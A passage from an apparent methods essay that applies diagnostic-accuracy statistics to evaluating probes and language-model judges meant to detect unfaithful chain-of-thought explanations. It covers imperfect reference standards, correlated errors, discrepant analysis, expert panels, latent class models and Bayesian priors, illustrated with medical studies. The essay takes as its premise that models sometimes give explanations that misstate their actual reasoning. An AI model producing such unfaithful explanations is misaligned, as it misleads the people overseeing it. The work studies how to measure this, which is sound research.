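apparent Sp_A = [(1 − p)·Sp_A·Sp_B + p(1 − Se_A)(1 − Se_B)] / [(1 − p)·Sp_B + p(1 − Se_B)]

B's predictive values make these easier to read. Only 60% of the explanations that B flags are unfaithful. A flags 80% of those, and it flags only 10% of the remainder, which is the right thing to do but counts as a string of misses. The result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The same reasoning for specificity leads to a compact rule for the Youden index:

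apparent J_A = J_A × (PPV_B + NPV_B − 1)

Here that is 0.70 × (0.60 + 0.86 − 1), or about 0.32. The factor in brackets is below 1 whenever B errs, so if the errors are independent, a flawed reference always makes an informative test look worse than it is.

The size of the bias depends on prevalence, the share of the model's explanations that are unfaithful. When prevalence is only 5%, B's positive predictive value falls to 16% and A's apparent sensitivity falls to 21%, although neither probe has changed. An evaluator who compared A with B on two models with different prevalences could easily conclude, mistakenly, that A works on one and fails on the other.

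### How culture misled researchers about melioidosis

If the reference never gives a false positive, its positive predictive value is 100% and the index test's sensitivity is estimated correctly. Only the specificity estimate is biased. This was roughly the case when culture was the reference for the ELISA in the Thai melioidosis study. Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues (2010) did the original latent class analysis of those 320 patients in *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, using culture and four antibody tests.

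Of the 201 patients with negative cultures, 54 tested positive on the ELISA. Earlier researchers counted all 54 as false positives and attributed them to antibodies to the bacterium that many healthy people in the region carry. According to the latent class model, culture had missed 78 of about 197 infected patients, and only about 3 of the 54 were false positives.

Limmathurotsakul and colleagues then compared the model's prevalence with the patients' clinical records. Besides the 119 patients with positive cultures, 34 counted as probable cases of melioidosis, nearly all because ultrasound showed typical abscesses in the liver or spleen. Another 83 counted as possible cases, most because they recovered on drugs that work against the disease. The true share therefore lies between 48% and 74%, a range that contains the model's 62% but is too wide to confirm it. A later review, *Burden and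 Risk Factors of Melioidosis in Southeast Asia*, still calls culture the gold standard, in the same sentence that gives its sensitivity as 60%.

If the two tests' errors are independent, the ELISA should detect the same share of infected patients whether or not culture caught them. It was positive in 82% of culture-positive patients, but the model's figures imply that it was positive in only about 65% of the infected patients culture missed. The difference could be due to chance, since the estimates are imprecise, but the two tests may also tend to miss the same people.

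### When the two tests share errors

Tests that work in similar ways often fail on the same cases. Obesity can lower the blood level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer, so a new PSA test will tend to miss the same cancers as an old one. If the old test is the reference, those shared misses count as correct results and raise the new test's estimated accuracy.

The formulas need one extra term for each group. Umemneku Chikere (2020), in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance*, writes the chance that both tests flag a truly positive case as

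Se_A·Se_B + ρ√[Se_A(1 − Se_A)·Se_B(1 − Se_B)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two results among such cases. A matching term applies to the truly negative ones.

Suppose two language-model judges are each as accurate as probe B, with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If their errors are independent, one judge measured against the other appears to have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 73%. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.8 among both unfaithful and faithful explanations, the judge being measured flags 315 of the 350 explanations that the reference judge flags and passes 615 of the 650 that it passes. Its apparent sensitivity is then 90% and its apparent specificity 95%, so a judge that misses three in ten unfaithful explanations and wrongly flags one in five faithful ones looks excellent. At a correlation of 0.4, the biases in apparent sensitivity happen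 to cancel, and it equals the true value of 70%.

An evaluator can't detect this from the table. Two judges with independent errors, each with 90% sensitivity and perfect specificity, would produce the same four counts if 39% of the explanations were unfaithful.

The activation classifiers in *Drop the Act* probably benefited in this way, since the same procedure produced both their training labels and the labels used to score them.

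### The repairs, as two reviews classify them

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard*, sorted the available methods into four groups. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, updated the review from 209 articles and kept four groups with slightly different borders:

- **Missing gold standard.** A gold standard exists, but only some patients receive it, and statisticians adjust for the rest. The update found 51 such methods.
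- **Correction.** The reference errs at known rates, and algebra removes the effect. There were seven of these.
- **Several imperfect tests.** Researchers combine them by a fixed rule, use one to settle disagreements between others, or ask a panel of experts. Latent class models, which drop the reference altogether, also belong here.
- **Other designs.** These include studies of agreement and validation, which asks whether a test's results are meaningful in practice without producing accuracy figures.

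The 51 methods for a missing gold standard extrapolate from cases that have a gold-standard verdict. They are of little use for everyday model explanations, because none of those explanations has such a verdict. The correction methods and the combinations of imperfect tests are more promising.

### Correcting with known error rates

The simplest correction estimates prevalence from a single test. A probe's flag rate is made up of its hits and its false alarms:

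flag rate = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + p·J

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

p = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / J

Probe A flags 31%, so p = (0.31 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.30, the true prevalence. Probe B's 35% and probe C's 25% give the same answer. The formula uses only one test, so it doesn't depend on conditional independence. It does assume that the evaluator knows the probe's sensitivity and specificity, and that both hold for the explanations being evaluated.

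Small errors in the assumed specificity can change the estimate substantially. If the evaluator assumes that probe A's specificity is 85% when it is 90%, the estimate drops to 25%, and assuming 95% raises it to 35%. For a model that is unfaithful only 5% of the time, assuming 85% gives an estimated prevalence of −2%. Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. With 100 explanations, probe B's flag rate has a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, which becomes ±19 points after the correction.

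A related correction recovers the accuracy of the index test. Umemneku Chikere gives the version by Staquet and colleagues, which for sensitivity takes the form

Se_A = [Sp_B × (A's flags) − (cases that A flags and B passes)] / [(B's flags) − N(1 − Sp_B)]

where N is the number of cases. With the counts in the first table, this is (0.80 × 310 − 128) / (350 − 200) = 120 / 150, or 80%. The matching formula for specificity gives 90%. Not every published correction does this well. One by Brenner, in the form that Umemneku Chikere states it, turns the apparent 52% into 41%, which is further from the truth. In her simulations, too, the Staquet method outperformed Brenner's.

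The Staquet correction depends on conditional independence. If the two earlier judges with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity have a mild correlation of 0.2, measuring one against the other gives uncorrected figures of 60% and 78%. The correction raises these to 93% and 90%, which are further from the true values than the uncorrected figures. With a correlation of 0.8, it gives an impossible sensitivity of 163%, so the evaluator can at least tell that an assumption has failed. With the mild correlation, the results contain no such sign. Rutjes and colleagues therefore recommend correction only where there is reliable information on how often the reference errs and how the errors correlate.

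Emerson and colleagues avoid the assumption by calculating the range of values that the data allow under any correlation. For probes A and B, their formulas give a range of 14% to 91% for A's sensitivity and 62% to 95% for its specificity. The table can't narrow these ranges further, even with B's error rates known exactly.

Researchers could do something similar for faithfulness by running a probe on explanations built to have a known correct verdict, measuring its error rates there, and using those rates to correct its flag rate on ordinary explanations. The weakness is that the error rates may be different on ordinary explanations. Young's data, in which the pipeline and Sonnet flagged different shares of the same chains, suggest a partial check. If each classifier's measured error rates applied to these chains, and both classifiers measured the same property, their corrected flag rates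 should agree to within sampling error. A large gap would show that at least one of those conditions had failed.

### Composite reference standards

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect tests by a rule that researchers fix in advance. With two tests, they can call a case positive if either test is positive or only if both are. Suppose the evaluator combines probes B and C, again with independent errors, and judges probe A against the result:

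| Reference for probe A | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | Share it flags | A's apparent sensitivity | A's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe B alone | 70% | 80% | 35% | 52% | 80% |
| Either B or C flags | 88% | 72% | 46% | 50% | 85% |
| Both B and C flag | 42% | 98% | 14% | 73% | 76% |
| The truth | 100% | 100% | 30% | 80% | 90% |

The "either" rule misses an unfaithful explanation only if both probes miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time, but it includes every false alarm from both probes. The "both" rule raises a false alarm only when both probes do, but it misses every unfaithful explanation that either probe misses. Neither rule gives a usable estimate of prevalence, and adding more probes doesn't solve the problem. Under an "either" rule, five independent probes with 90% specificity each have a combined specificity of only 59%.

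Tang and colleagues proposed a "dual composite reference standard", which takes the index test's sensitivity from the "both" rule and its specificity from the "either" rule. For probe A, this gives a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 85%, much closer to the truth than the estimates from probe B alone.

Composite reference standards remain popular. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues (2026) looked for studies that had established a new reference standard for a particular condition. Five of the six they found had built a composite. They also found that formal guidance on when to accept a new standard is still lacking.

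Including the index test in the composite reference standard builds in some agreement between the two, a problem called incorporation bias. For example, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea testing, lists a 2014 study that compared four assays and counted a patient as infected if at least two of those same four were positive.

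Faithfulness researchers already use a composite, though not under that name. Young's pipeline flags a chain only if both the keyword search and the vote of three language models flag it, so it flags fewer chains than the search alone. Using the pipeline to judge the keyword search would introduce incorporation bias. The search would have a sensitivity of 100%, because the pipeline can't flag a chain that the search didn't flag.

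If a hint test and an unlearning test measure different properties, combining them with an "either" rule defines a third property, and probe A's accuracy against the composite is its accuracy at detecting that third property. The rule may still seem natural for faithfulness, because each test can detect failures that the other can't.

### Discrepant analysis

Retesting everyone is expensive, so some laboratories retest only the cases in which the index test and the reference disagree. They use the result of a third test, the resolver, for those cases and accept the original result wherever the first two tests agree. This method is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* explains why laboratories understandably adopted it. A new test may be more sensitive than the reference, and many of its apparent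 false positives may then be real infections.

Using another test to resolve disagreements with the reference standard can make the results look impressive. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* evaluated a test for two bacteria that infect the lungs, and first found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96% for one of them. After the researchers resolved the disagreements this way, both figures were 100%.

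Errors shared by the first two tests never reach the resolver. In the running example, probes A and B disagree on 296 explanations. Even if a perfect resolver settles all of them, the 14 faithful explanations that both probes flagged still count as hits for A, and the 18 unfaithful ones that both passed still count as correct passes. A's sensitivity comes out as 254 of 296, or 86%, and its specificity as 648 of 704, or 92%, and both are too high. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, made the point about DNA tests for chlamydia that the upward bias remains even when the resolving test is perfect.

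These figures are closer to the truth than the 52% and 80% from the plain comparison with probe B, which may be part of the appeal of discrepant analysis. But the method can also make a useless test look informative. Suppose a probe flags 30% of explanations at random. Compared directly with probe B, it has an apparent sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, so J is 0, as it should be. After discrepant analysis with a perfect resolver, the figures are 47% and 77%, and J is 0.24. J rises because the resolver rechecks every disagreement, and may decide it in the random probe's favor, but never checks the cases where the two probes agreed by chance.

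Shared errors inflate the accuracy estimates further. The two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 disagree on only 70 of the 1,000 explanations. Even if those disagreements are resolved perfectly, a judge with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 80% appears to have 96% and 97%.

The US Food and Drug Administration has warned against the practice since 2007, and its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also note that researchers generally advise against it, but the flowchart in Umemneku Chikere's thesis still offers it as an alternative to latent class analysis. Modified versions also send a sample of the agreements to the resolver. This addresses the cause of the bias, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues think more research is needed to show whether it removes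 enough of the bias.

An evaluator of explanations could fall into the same practice by running two cheap judges on every chain and sending only the disagreements to a person or a stronger model. Zaman and Srivastava used a one-sided version, running their unlearning probe only on chains that a hint test had flagged. That was reasonable for their purpose of showing that some flags are doubtful. It would not work for estimating accuracy, because it can reveal false alarms but not unfaithful chains that the test missed. Either design would also need to check a random sample of the remaining chains.

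### Expert panels

For some conditions, no single test can serve as a reference, so doctors ask a panel of experts to decide from the whole patient record. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reviewed 318 studies that did this. The typical panel had three members. In 33% of the studies, the experts judged separately and a rule such as a majority vote combined their verdicts. In 27% they discussed every case, and in 11% they discussed only the cases they had disagreed on. Another 8% called in an extra expert to break ties. In about a fifth of the studies, the reviewers could not tell how the panel had reached its decisions.

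A panel works as a reference only if its errors are rare and unrelated to those of the index test. Showing the panel the index test's result risks making the errors related, yet 18% of the studies did so. The argument for showing it is that experts with more information should make better diagnoses. *Hydration Status in Geriatric Patients* makes this argument for its own panel, but warns that the accuracy figures may therefore be too high. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding the result because nobody can predict which effect will be larger.

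They also advise strongly against dropping patients on whom the experts disagree. Those tend to be the hard cases, so dropping them makes the index test look better than it is. This casts doubt on the dual composite standard too, because both of its figures come from cases where B and C agree. It therefore gives the same 73% and 85% as dropping every disagreement. Those figures are somewhat too low if errors are independent, but they could just as well be too high if some explanations are hard for every probe.

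Only 5% of the studies asked the experts how certain they were. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend asking, because forcing experts to answer yes or no can bias the accuracy estimate. *The LEADING guideline* now sets out reporting standards for diagnoses made by expert panels.

A panel that only read explanations would be a poor reference for faithfulness, because participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment barely beat guessing. A better panel would also see the results of interventions, such as how the answer changed when someone removed a hint or a reasoning step, but not the result of the probe under evaluation. A cheaper option is a panel of language models like the three in Young's pipeline. If each had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, and their errors were independent, a majority vote would raise these to 78% and 90%. If they all made the same errors, the vote would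 be no better than a single judge, but their agreement would make it look far more reliable.

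## Latent class models: accuracy from agreement alone

All the repairs described so far require outside information, such as known error rates or a trusted panel. A latent class model uses only the results of several tests on the same cases, and treats each case's true status as a hidden ("latent") variable. To do this, it relies on assumptions, mainly conditional independence.

### Why agreement is informative

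Probes A and B from the running example flag 31% and 35% of explanations, respectively. If they flagged explanations at random, they would both flag the same explanation about 10.9% of the time, but they do so 18.2% of the time. If their errors are independent, this surplus must arise because both probes respond to whether an explanation is unfaithful.

A third probe helps show which probe responds best to the hidden status. A's verdicts are more closely associated with B's and C's than B's and C's are with each other. If the three are connected only through the hidden status, A's verdicts must be the most closely associated with it.

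The next table shows the verdicts of all three probes on 10,000 explanations, 3,000 of them unfaithful. (Ten times the earlier number keeps the counts whole.)

| A | B | C | Unfaithful | Faithful | Total | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | flags | 1,008 | 14 | 1,022 | 99% |
| flags | flags | passes | 672 | 126 | 798 | 84% |
| flags | passes | flags | 432 | 56 | 488 | 89% |
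| flags | passes | passes | 288 | 504 | 792 | 36% |
| passes | flags | flags | 252 | 126 | 378 | 67% |
| passes | flags | passes | 168 | 1,134 | 1,302 | 13% |
| passes | passes | flags | 108 | 504 | 612 | 18% |
| passes | passes | passes | 72 | 4,536 | 4,608 | 2% |

An evaluator sees only the column of totals. The aim is to recover the rest of the table from it.

### The likelihood, and how many tests it needs

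Write y = 1 when a probe flags an explanation and y = 0 when it passes it. Under conditional independence, the two-class model gives the probability of any pattern of verdicts as a sum over the two possible truths:

P(y_1, …, y_K) = p·∏ Se_k^y_k (1 − Se_k)^(1−y_k) + (1 − p)·∏ (1 − Sp_k)^y_k Sp_k^(1−y_k)

The first product is the chance of the pattern if the explanation is unfaithful, and the second is its chance if the explanation is faithful. For example, the probability that only A flags is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0792, which matches the 792 in the table. The likelihood of a whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all the explanations, and the usual estimates are the values of p, Se and Sp that maximize it.

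Whether the data can determine those values depends first on counting. Each test adds two unknowns, its sensitivity and its specificity, and the prevalence is one more. K tests produce 2^K patterns, but once the total is fixed the last count follows from the others, so only 2^K − 1 of them are free. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, set the two numbers side by side:

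| Tests | Unknowns | Free counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Two tests in one population are therefore not enough to determine the answer, however many cases the evaluator collects. Three tests are just enough, but the model then has as many parameters as free counts, so it will normally reproduce the data exactly, and a good fit is no evidence that its assumptions hold. Four tests leave six spare counts for checking the fit, although Walter and Irwig warn that the check may miss real violations of the assumptions.

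The three tests can be three runs of the same test. *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* describes a "Rule of Three", under which a single test needs at least three observations per person. For a language-model judge, that would mean three verdicts on each explanation. But a judge that misreads an explanation once will probably misread it again, so errors are unlikely to be independent across runs.

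### Solving for three tests

For three tests, Pepe and Janes (2005) derived formulas in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* that give the answer with simple arithmetic instead of a search algorithm. The logic is easiest to follow in terms of averages and covariances.

Let D be 1 for an unfaithful explanation and 0 for a faithful one. Since J is the difference between a probe's flag rates in the two groups, the probe's verdict is

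y_k = (1 − Sp_k) + J_k·D + error_k

where the error averages zero in both groups. Under conditional independence, the probes can vary together only through D. The variance of D is v = p(1 − p). This gives each pair of probes the covariance

c_AB = v·J_A·J_B

and likewise for A with C and B with C. The third central moment, T, is the average product of all three verdicts' deviations from their own means:

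T = v(1 − 2p)·J_A·J_B·J_C

All four quantities come straight from the totals. A and B jointly flag 18.2% of explanations, and 0.182 − 0.31 × 0.35 = 0.0735. The same calculation gives 0.0735 for A and C and 0.0525 for B and C. For the third moment, writing m for the share of explanations that the named probes all flag,

T = m_ABC − m_AB·m_C − m_AC·m_B − m_BC·m_A + 2·m_A·m_B·m_C

which comes to 0.1022 − 0.0455 − 0.0529 − 0.0434 + 0.0543 = 0.0147.

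The covariances alone already reveal relative accuracy. Dividing the covariance of A and C by that of B and C leaves J_A / J_B = 0.0735 / 0.0525 = 1.4, so A's Youden index is 1.4 times B's. To get the prevalence, square T and divide by the product of the three covariances. Every J cancels:

T² / (c_AB·c_AC·c_BC) = (1 − 2p)² / v = 1/v − 4

The left side is 0.762, so v = 1 / 4.762 = 0.21. The prevalence must satisfy p(1 − p) = 0.21, which leaves 0.3 or 0.7. Take 0.3 for now. The remaining steps are

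J_A² = c_AB·c_AC / (v·c_BC) = 0.1029 / 0.21 = 0.49, so J_A = 0.7

Se_A = A's flag rate + (1 − p)·J_A = 0.31 + 0.49 = 0.80

Sp_A = 1 − A's flag rate + p·J_A = 0.69 + 0.21 = 0.90

Probes B and C come out at 70% and 80%, and at 60% and 90%, exactly as they should.

Pepe and Janes found it puzzling that the prevalence estimate depends only on how the three-way association compares with the pairwise ones, and not directly on how often each test is positive. The reason is that the ratio of T to the square root of the product of the three covariances equals (1 − 2p)/√v, which is the skewness, or lopsidedness, of D. This holds whatever the tests' error rates. The skewness is zero when half the explanations are unfaithful and grows as unfaithful ones become rarer.

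This is also the fragile part of the method. If the pairwise figures stayed the same but T were 0.0100 instead of 0.0147, the estimated prevalence would rise from 30% to 36%. Chance could easily produce that change in a sample of 1,000, since it takes a shift of only about five explanations in each of the eight patterns.

Real data show the same imprecision. In an example from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, checking for thickening of the lung lining. All three saw it in 34 men, exactly two saw it in 42, one saw it in 103 and none in 1,513. The model estimates the prevalence at 5.4%, the three sensitivities at 76%, 64% and 75%, and the specificities at 96% or more. The formulas above give the same answers. But the standard errors are 2.3 percentage points for the prevalence and 11 to 17 points for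 the sensitivities, because only an estimated 90 or so of the men had the condition.

If the radiologists' majority vote had been the reference standard instead, their sensitivities would have looked 9 to 11 points higher because of incorporation bias. The latent class estimates avoid that bias, but shared errors would still inflate them. Walter and Irwig note that the second radiologist's estimated sensitivity might be low only because the other two tended to make the same mistakes.

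Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, state the same covariance and third-moment equations for three language-model judges that decide whether an AI agent completed its task. They still prefer to have people check a random sample of the judges' verdicts, and they use the three-judge estimate only to see how much the results depend on assumptions. This safer option is mostly unavailable for faithfulness, because people cannot tell from an explanation whether it is faithful.

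### Which class is which

The equation p(1 − p) = 0.21 has two solutions, and the data cannot distinguish them because both predict the same eight counts. In the second, 70% of explanations are unfaithful and every J is negative. Probe A then has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 20%, so it flags 80% of faithful explanations but only 10% of unfaithful ones. The second solution is the first with the names of the two classes exchanged, which statisticians call label switching. The exchange turns p into 1 − p, each sensitivity into one minus the old specificity, and each specificity into one minus the old sensitivity.

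The analyst must rule out the mirror image on other grounds, usually by assuming that J is above zero. When all three covariances are positive, the three J values must share a sign, so it is enough to know that one probe's J is positive. If a probe's J is exactly zero, its covariances with the other two are also zero, the formulas divide zero by zero, and the three-test method reduces to the two-test one.

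Assuming that J is positive is weaker than assuming that a test is usually right. For example, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits latent class models to repeated verdicts from a language model. The smallest language model it evaluated accepted 88% of correct answers but also 79% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.09. Taking the majority of that model's repeated verdicts would accept wrong answers even more consistently. A latent class model can in principle still learn from these verdicts, because they favor correct answers slightly, but it recovers the true labels poorly when J is that small.

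### Two tests in two populations

Three probes that err independently may be hard to find. Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two such probes are enough if the evaluator applies both to two populations with different prevalences and each probe is equally accurate in both populations. There are then six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six free counts, three from each population's two-by-two table.

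Suppose an evaluator runs probes A and B on two language models. The first model's explanations are unfaithful 30% of the time and the second's 60%. A flags 31% of the first model's explanations and 52% of the second's. B flags 35% and 50%. The covariance between the two probes' flags is 0.0735 for the first model and 0.084 for the second.

Because the error rates are constant, any change in a probe's flag rate between models comes from the change in prevalence, and equals (p_2 − p_1)·J. That is 0.21 for A and 0.15 for B. Dividing each covariance by the product of these two differences, 0.0315, cancels the J values:

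p_1(1 − p_1) / (p_2 − p_1)² = 2.33

p_2(1 − p_2) / (p_2 − p_1)² = 2.67

The two prevalences are either 0.3 and 0.6 or their complements, 0.7 and 0.4. With the first pair, J_A = 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7 and J_B = 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, and the error rates follow as before. If the prevalences were equal, both differences would be zero and the division would be undefined, even though the number of unknowns would still match the number of equations. If the prevalences are close but not equal, the estimates are unstable.

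Hui and Walter's own data concern two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a Missouri sanatorium:

| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
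| Estimated prevalence | 2.7% | 71.7% |

They estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and falsely flagged 0.7% of healthy people, while Tine missed 3.1% and falsely flagged 1.6%. As a check, they looked at 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, of whom Mantoux had missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study, so the comparison supports the estimated sensitivities only there. It doesn't test the specificities, or whether the tests miss the same share of cases in the school district. Independence is also harder to justify for two skin tests. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

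#### If accuracy isn't constant

If probe A's sensitivity is 80% on the first of the two language models but only 70% on the second, and everything else stays the same, the Hui-Walter solution puts the prevalences at 37.5% and 64% instead of 30% and 60%. It estimates A's sensitivity at 66%, which is below both true values, and B's specificity at 86%, although the true value is still 80%. These estimates look plausible and reproduce all the counts exactly. A third population would help because it would give nine free counts for seven unknowns, and the two extra counts could reveal a bad fit.

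Ameur and colleagues work out the bias in the Rogan-Gladen correction when accuracy isn't constant. If the evaluator assumes Se and Sp but the real values are Se′ and Sp′, the estimated prevalence is off by

[p(Se′ − Se) + (1 − p)(Sp − Sp′)] / J

where J comes from the assumed values. If the evaluator corrects with probe A's error rates, but on some new model the probe performs like probe C, the bias is 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.80) / 0.70, or about −9 points. A model that is unfaithful 30% of the time would appear to be unfaithful 21% of the time.

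Such shifts can be large for language-model judges. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that assessed AI agents working on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest. In Ameur and colleagues' own simulations with four agents, correcting every agent with the same two error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Chains of thought also vary in length, and some models write longer ones than others.

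The populations therefore have to meet two conflicting requirements. They should differ a lot in prevalence, but whatever makes them differ shouldn't affect how hard the cases are to judge. Pereira, Louzada and colleagues (2012), in *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, extended the design to any number of tests and populations and applied it to Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. They grouped 90 blood donors by an earlier result (positive, negative or inconclusive) on an antibody test that was also one of the six tests they evaluated. This grouping separates high prevalence from low, but someone whose first result was inconclusive is probably also a harder case when tested again, in which case accuracy isn't constant across the groups.

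### Fitting the model by expectation-maximisation

Simple formulas no longer work when there are more tests, more than two categories or missing verdicts. The usual method then is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) applied it to medical observers who disagree. In one of the paper's datasets, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The model for this dataset has 63 unknowns, of which 60 are error rates.

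The algorithm uses provisional error rates to calculate how likely each case is to be positive, uses those probabilities to calculate better error rates, and repeats. In the running example, a majority vote is a convenient starting point. At least two of the three probes flag 2,686 of the 10,000 explanations, so the first estimate of prevalence is 26.9%. If the vote were right, the probes' sensitivities would be 86%, 82% and 70%.

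Bayes' rule then replaces each yes-or-no guess with a probability. An explanation that only probe A flagged had counted as faithful, but now it counts as 17% unfaithful. Recalculating the sensitivities with these probabilities as weights gives 83%, 76% and 66%, and another round gives 83%, 74% and 64%. The estimates are moving toward the true values of 80%, 70% and 60%, but the prevalence estimate has hardly changed and will need many more rounds. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It never lowers the likelihood, but the final estimates can depend on the starting values. Starting with the two classes swapped leads to the mirror-image solution.

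The final probabilities, in the last column of the table of verdicts, are useful in themselves. An explanation that all three probes flag is 99% likely to be unfaithful, and one that only A flags is 36% likely to be. The probability depends on which probes flag an explanation as well as how many. If exactly two probes flag it, the probability is 89% when they are A and C, but only 67% when they are B and C.

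Evaluators of language models already use Dawid and Skene's model to combine the verdicts of several judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the uncertainty in the final probabilities to flag combined verdicts that are likely to be wrong. The method helps little if the judges share errors. With the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), it closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

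### What priors add when the data fall short

An evaluator with two tests and one population has five unknowns and three free counts. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, faced this problem with *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. Their data came from 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983:

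| | Stool test positive | Stool test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody test positive | 38 | 87 | 125 |
| Antibody test negative | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Total | 40 | 122 | 162 |

The stool test suggests that 25% of the refugees had the worm, and the antibody test suggests 77%. Both figures are suspect, because a technician examining stool under a microscope often misses the parasite, while antibodies can linger after a cure or react to some other infection.

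Many combinations of error rates fit this table exactly. If the stool test never gives a false positive and the antibody test has a specificity of 90%, the prevalence is 79%. If the stool test has a specificity of 95% and the antibody test 50%, the prevalence is 55%. Testing 100 times as many refugees would not help to choose between these estimates if the proportions in the table stayed the same.

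Earlier methods dealt with this by fixing some of the error rates at assumed values. Joseph and colleagues instead gave each unknown a prior distribution, a description of how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the data. Experts at the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases reviewed the literature and gave a range for each error rate that they thought was 95% likely to contain it. The range was 5% to 45% for the stool test's sensitivity, for instance, and 35% to 100% for the antibody test's specificity. For the prevalence, every value from 0 to 100% was considered equally plausible.

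The researchers then turned each range into a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, *a* and *b*. A beta prior carries roughly as much information as an earlier sample with *a* successes and *b* failures. The prior for the stool test's specificity had *a* = 71.25 and *b* = 3.75, which is like having already tested 75 uninfected people and correctly cleared about 71.

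Bayes' theorem combines the priors with the likelihood into a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value is after seeing the data. Joseph and colleagues approximated it with a Gibbs sampler, a random counterpart of the EM algorithm. Using provisional error rates, the sampler draws a number of truly infected people for each cell of the table. From those numbers it draws new error rates and a new prevalence, and then it starts again. The researchers ran 20,500 cycles and discarded the first 500. The results, with the range that holds 95% of the probability in brackets, were:

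| | Prior median | Posterior median |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% (3–98%) | 76% (52–91%) |
| Stool test, sensitivity | 24% (7–47%) | 31% (22–44%) |
| Stool test, specificity | 95% (89–99%) | 96% (91–99%) |
| Antibody test, sensitivity | 81% (63–92%) | 89% (80–95%) |
| Antibody test, specificity | 72% (31–96%) | 67% (36–95%) |

The data narrowed the ranges for prevalence and both sensitivities but barely changed the experts' beliefs about the specificities. At a prevalence of 76%, only about 39 of the 162 refugees were free of the worm, and only they provide information about specificity. For the stool test, the prior carries as much weight as 75 imaginary uninfected people, almost twice the number in the data.

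The prevalence estimate therefore depends partly on the experts' opinion. When Joseph and colleagues widened every prior range by 10 percentage points, the lower limit for prevalence fell from 52% to 41%. Narrowing the ranges by the same amount raised it to 58%. Replacing the priors with fixed error rates would be a much stronger assumption. With the antibody test alone, the experts' priors give a prevalence between 23% and 99%. Fixing that test's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 70% narrows the range to between 78% and 99% with the same data.

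A third test reduces the dependence on opinion. Krolewiecki, Koukounari and colleagues (2018), in *Transrenal DNA-based diagnosis of Strongyloides stercoralis (Grassi, 1879) infection*, tested 359 people in northern Argentina for the same worm, using a stool test, an antibody test and a new test for the parasite's DNA in urine. They assumed the tests were conditionally independent because they measure biologically different things. They gave the new test and the prevalence flat priors, which favour no value over another.

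The antibody test was positive in 37% of people and the DNA test in 31%, but the two agreed little better than chance (kappa 0.13). Given this weak agreement, the model estimated that both tests produce many false positives, with specificities of 72% and 77%, and that prevalence was only 14% in children under 15 and 20% in everyone else.

### Reporting the assumptions

Readers need to see the priors and assumptions because so much depends on them. STARD, the standard checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, is for studies where the true disease status is known. *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* (2017) presents a modified version, STARD-BLCM. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists it as covering the design, conduct and results of such studies.

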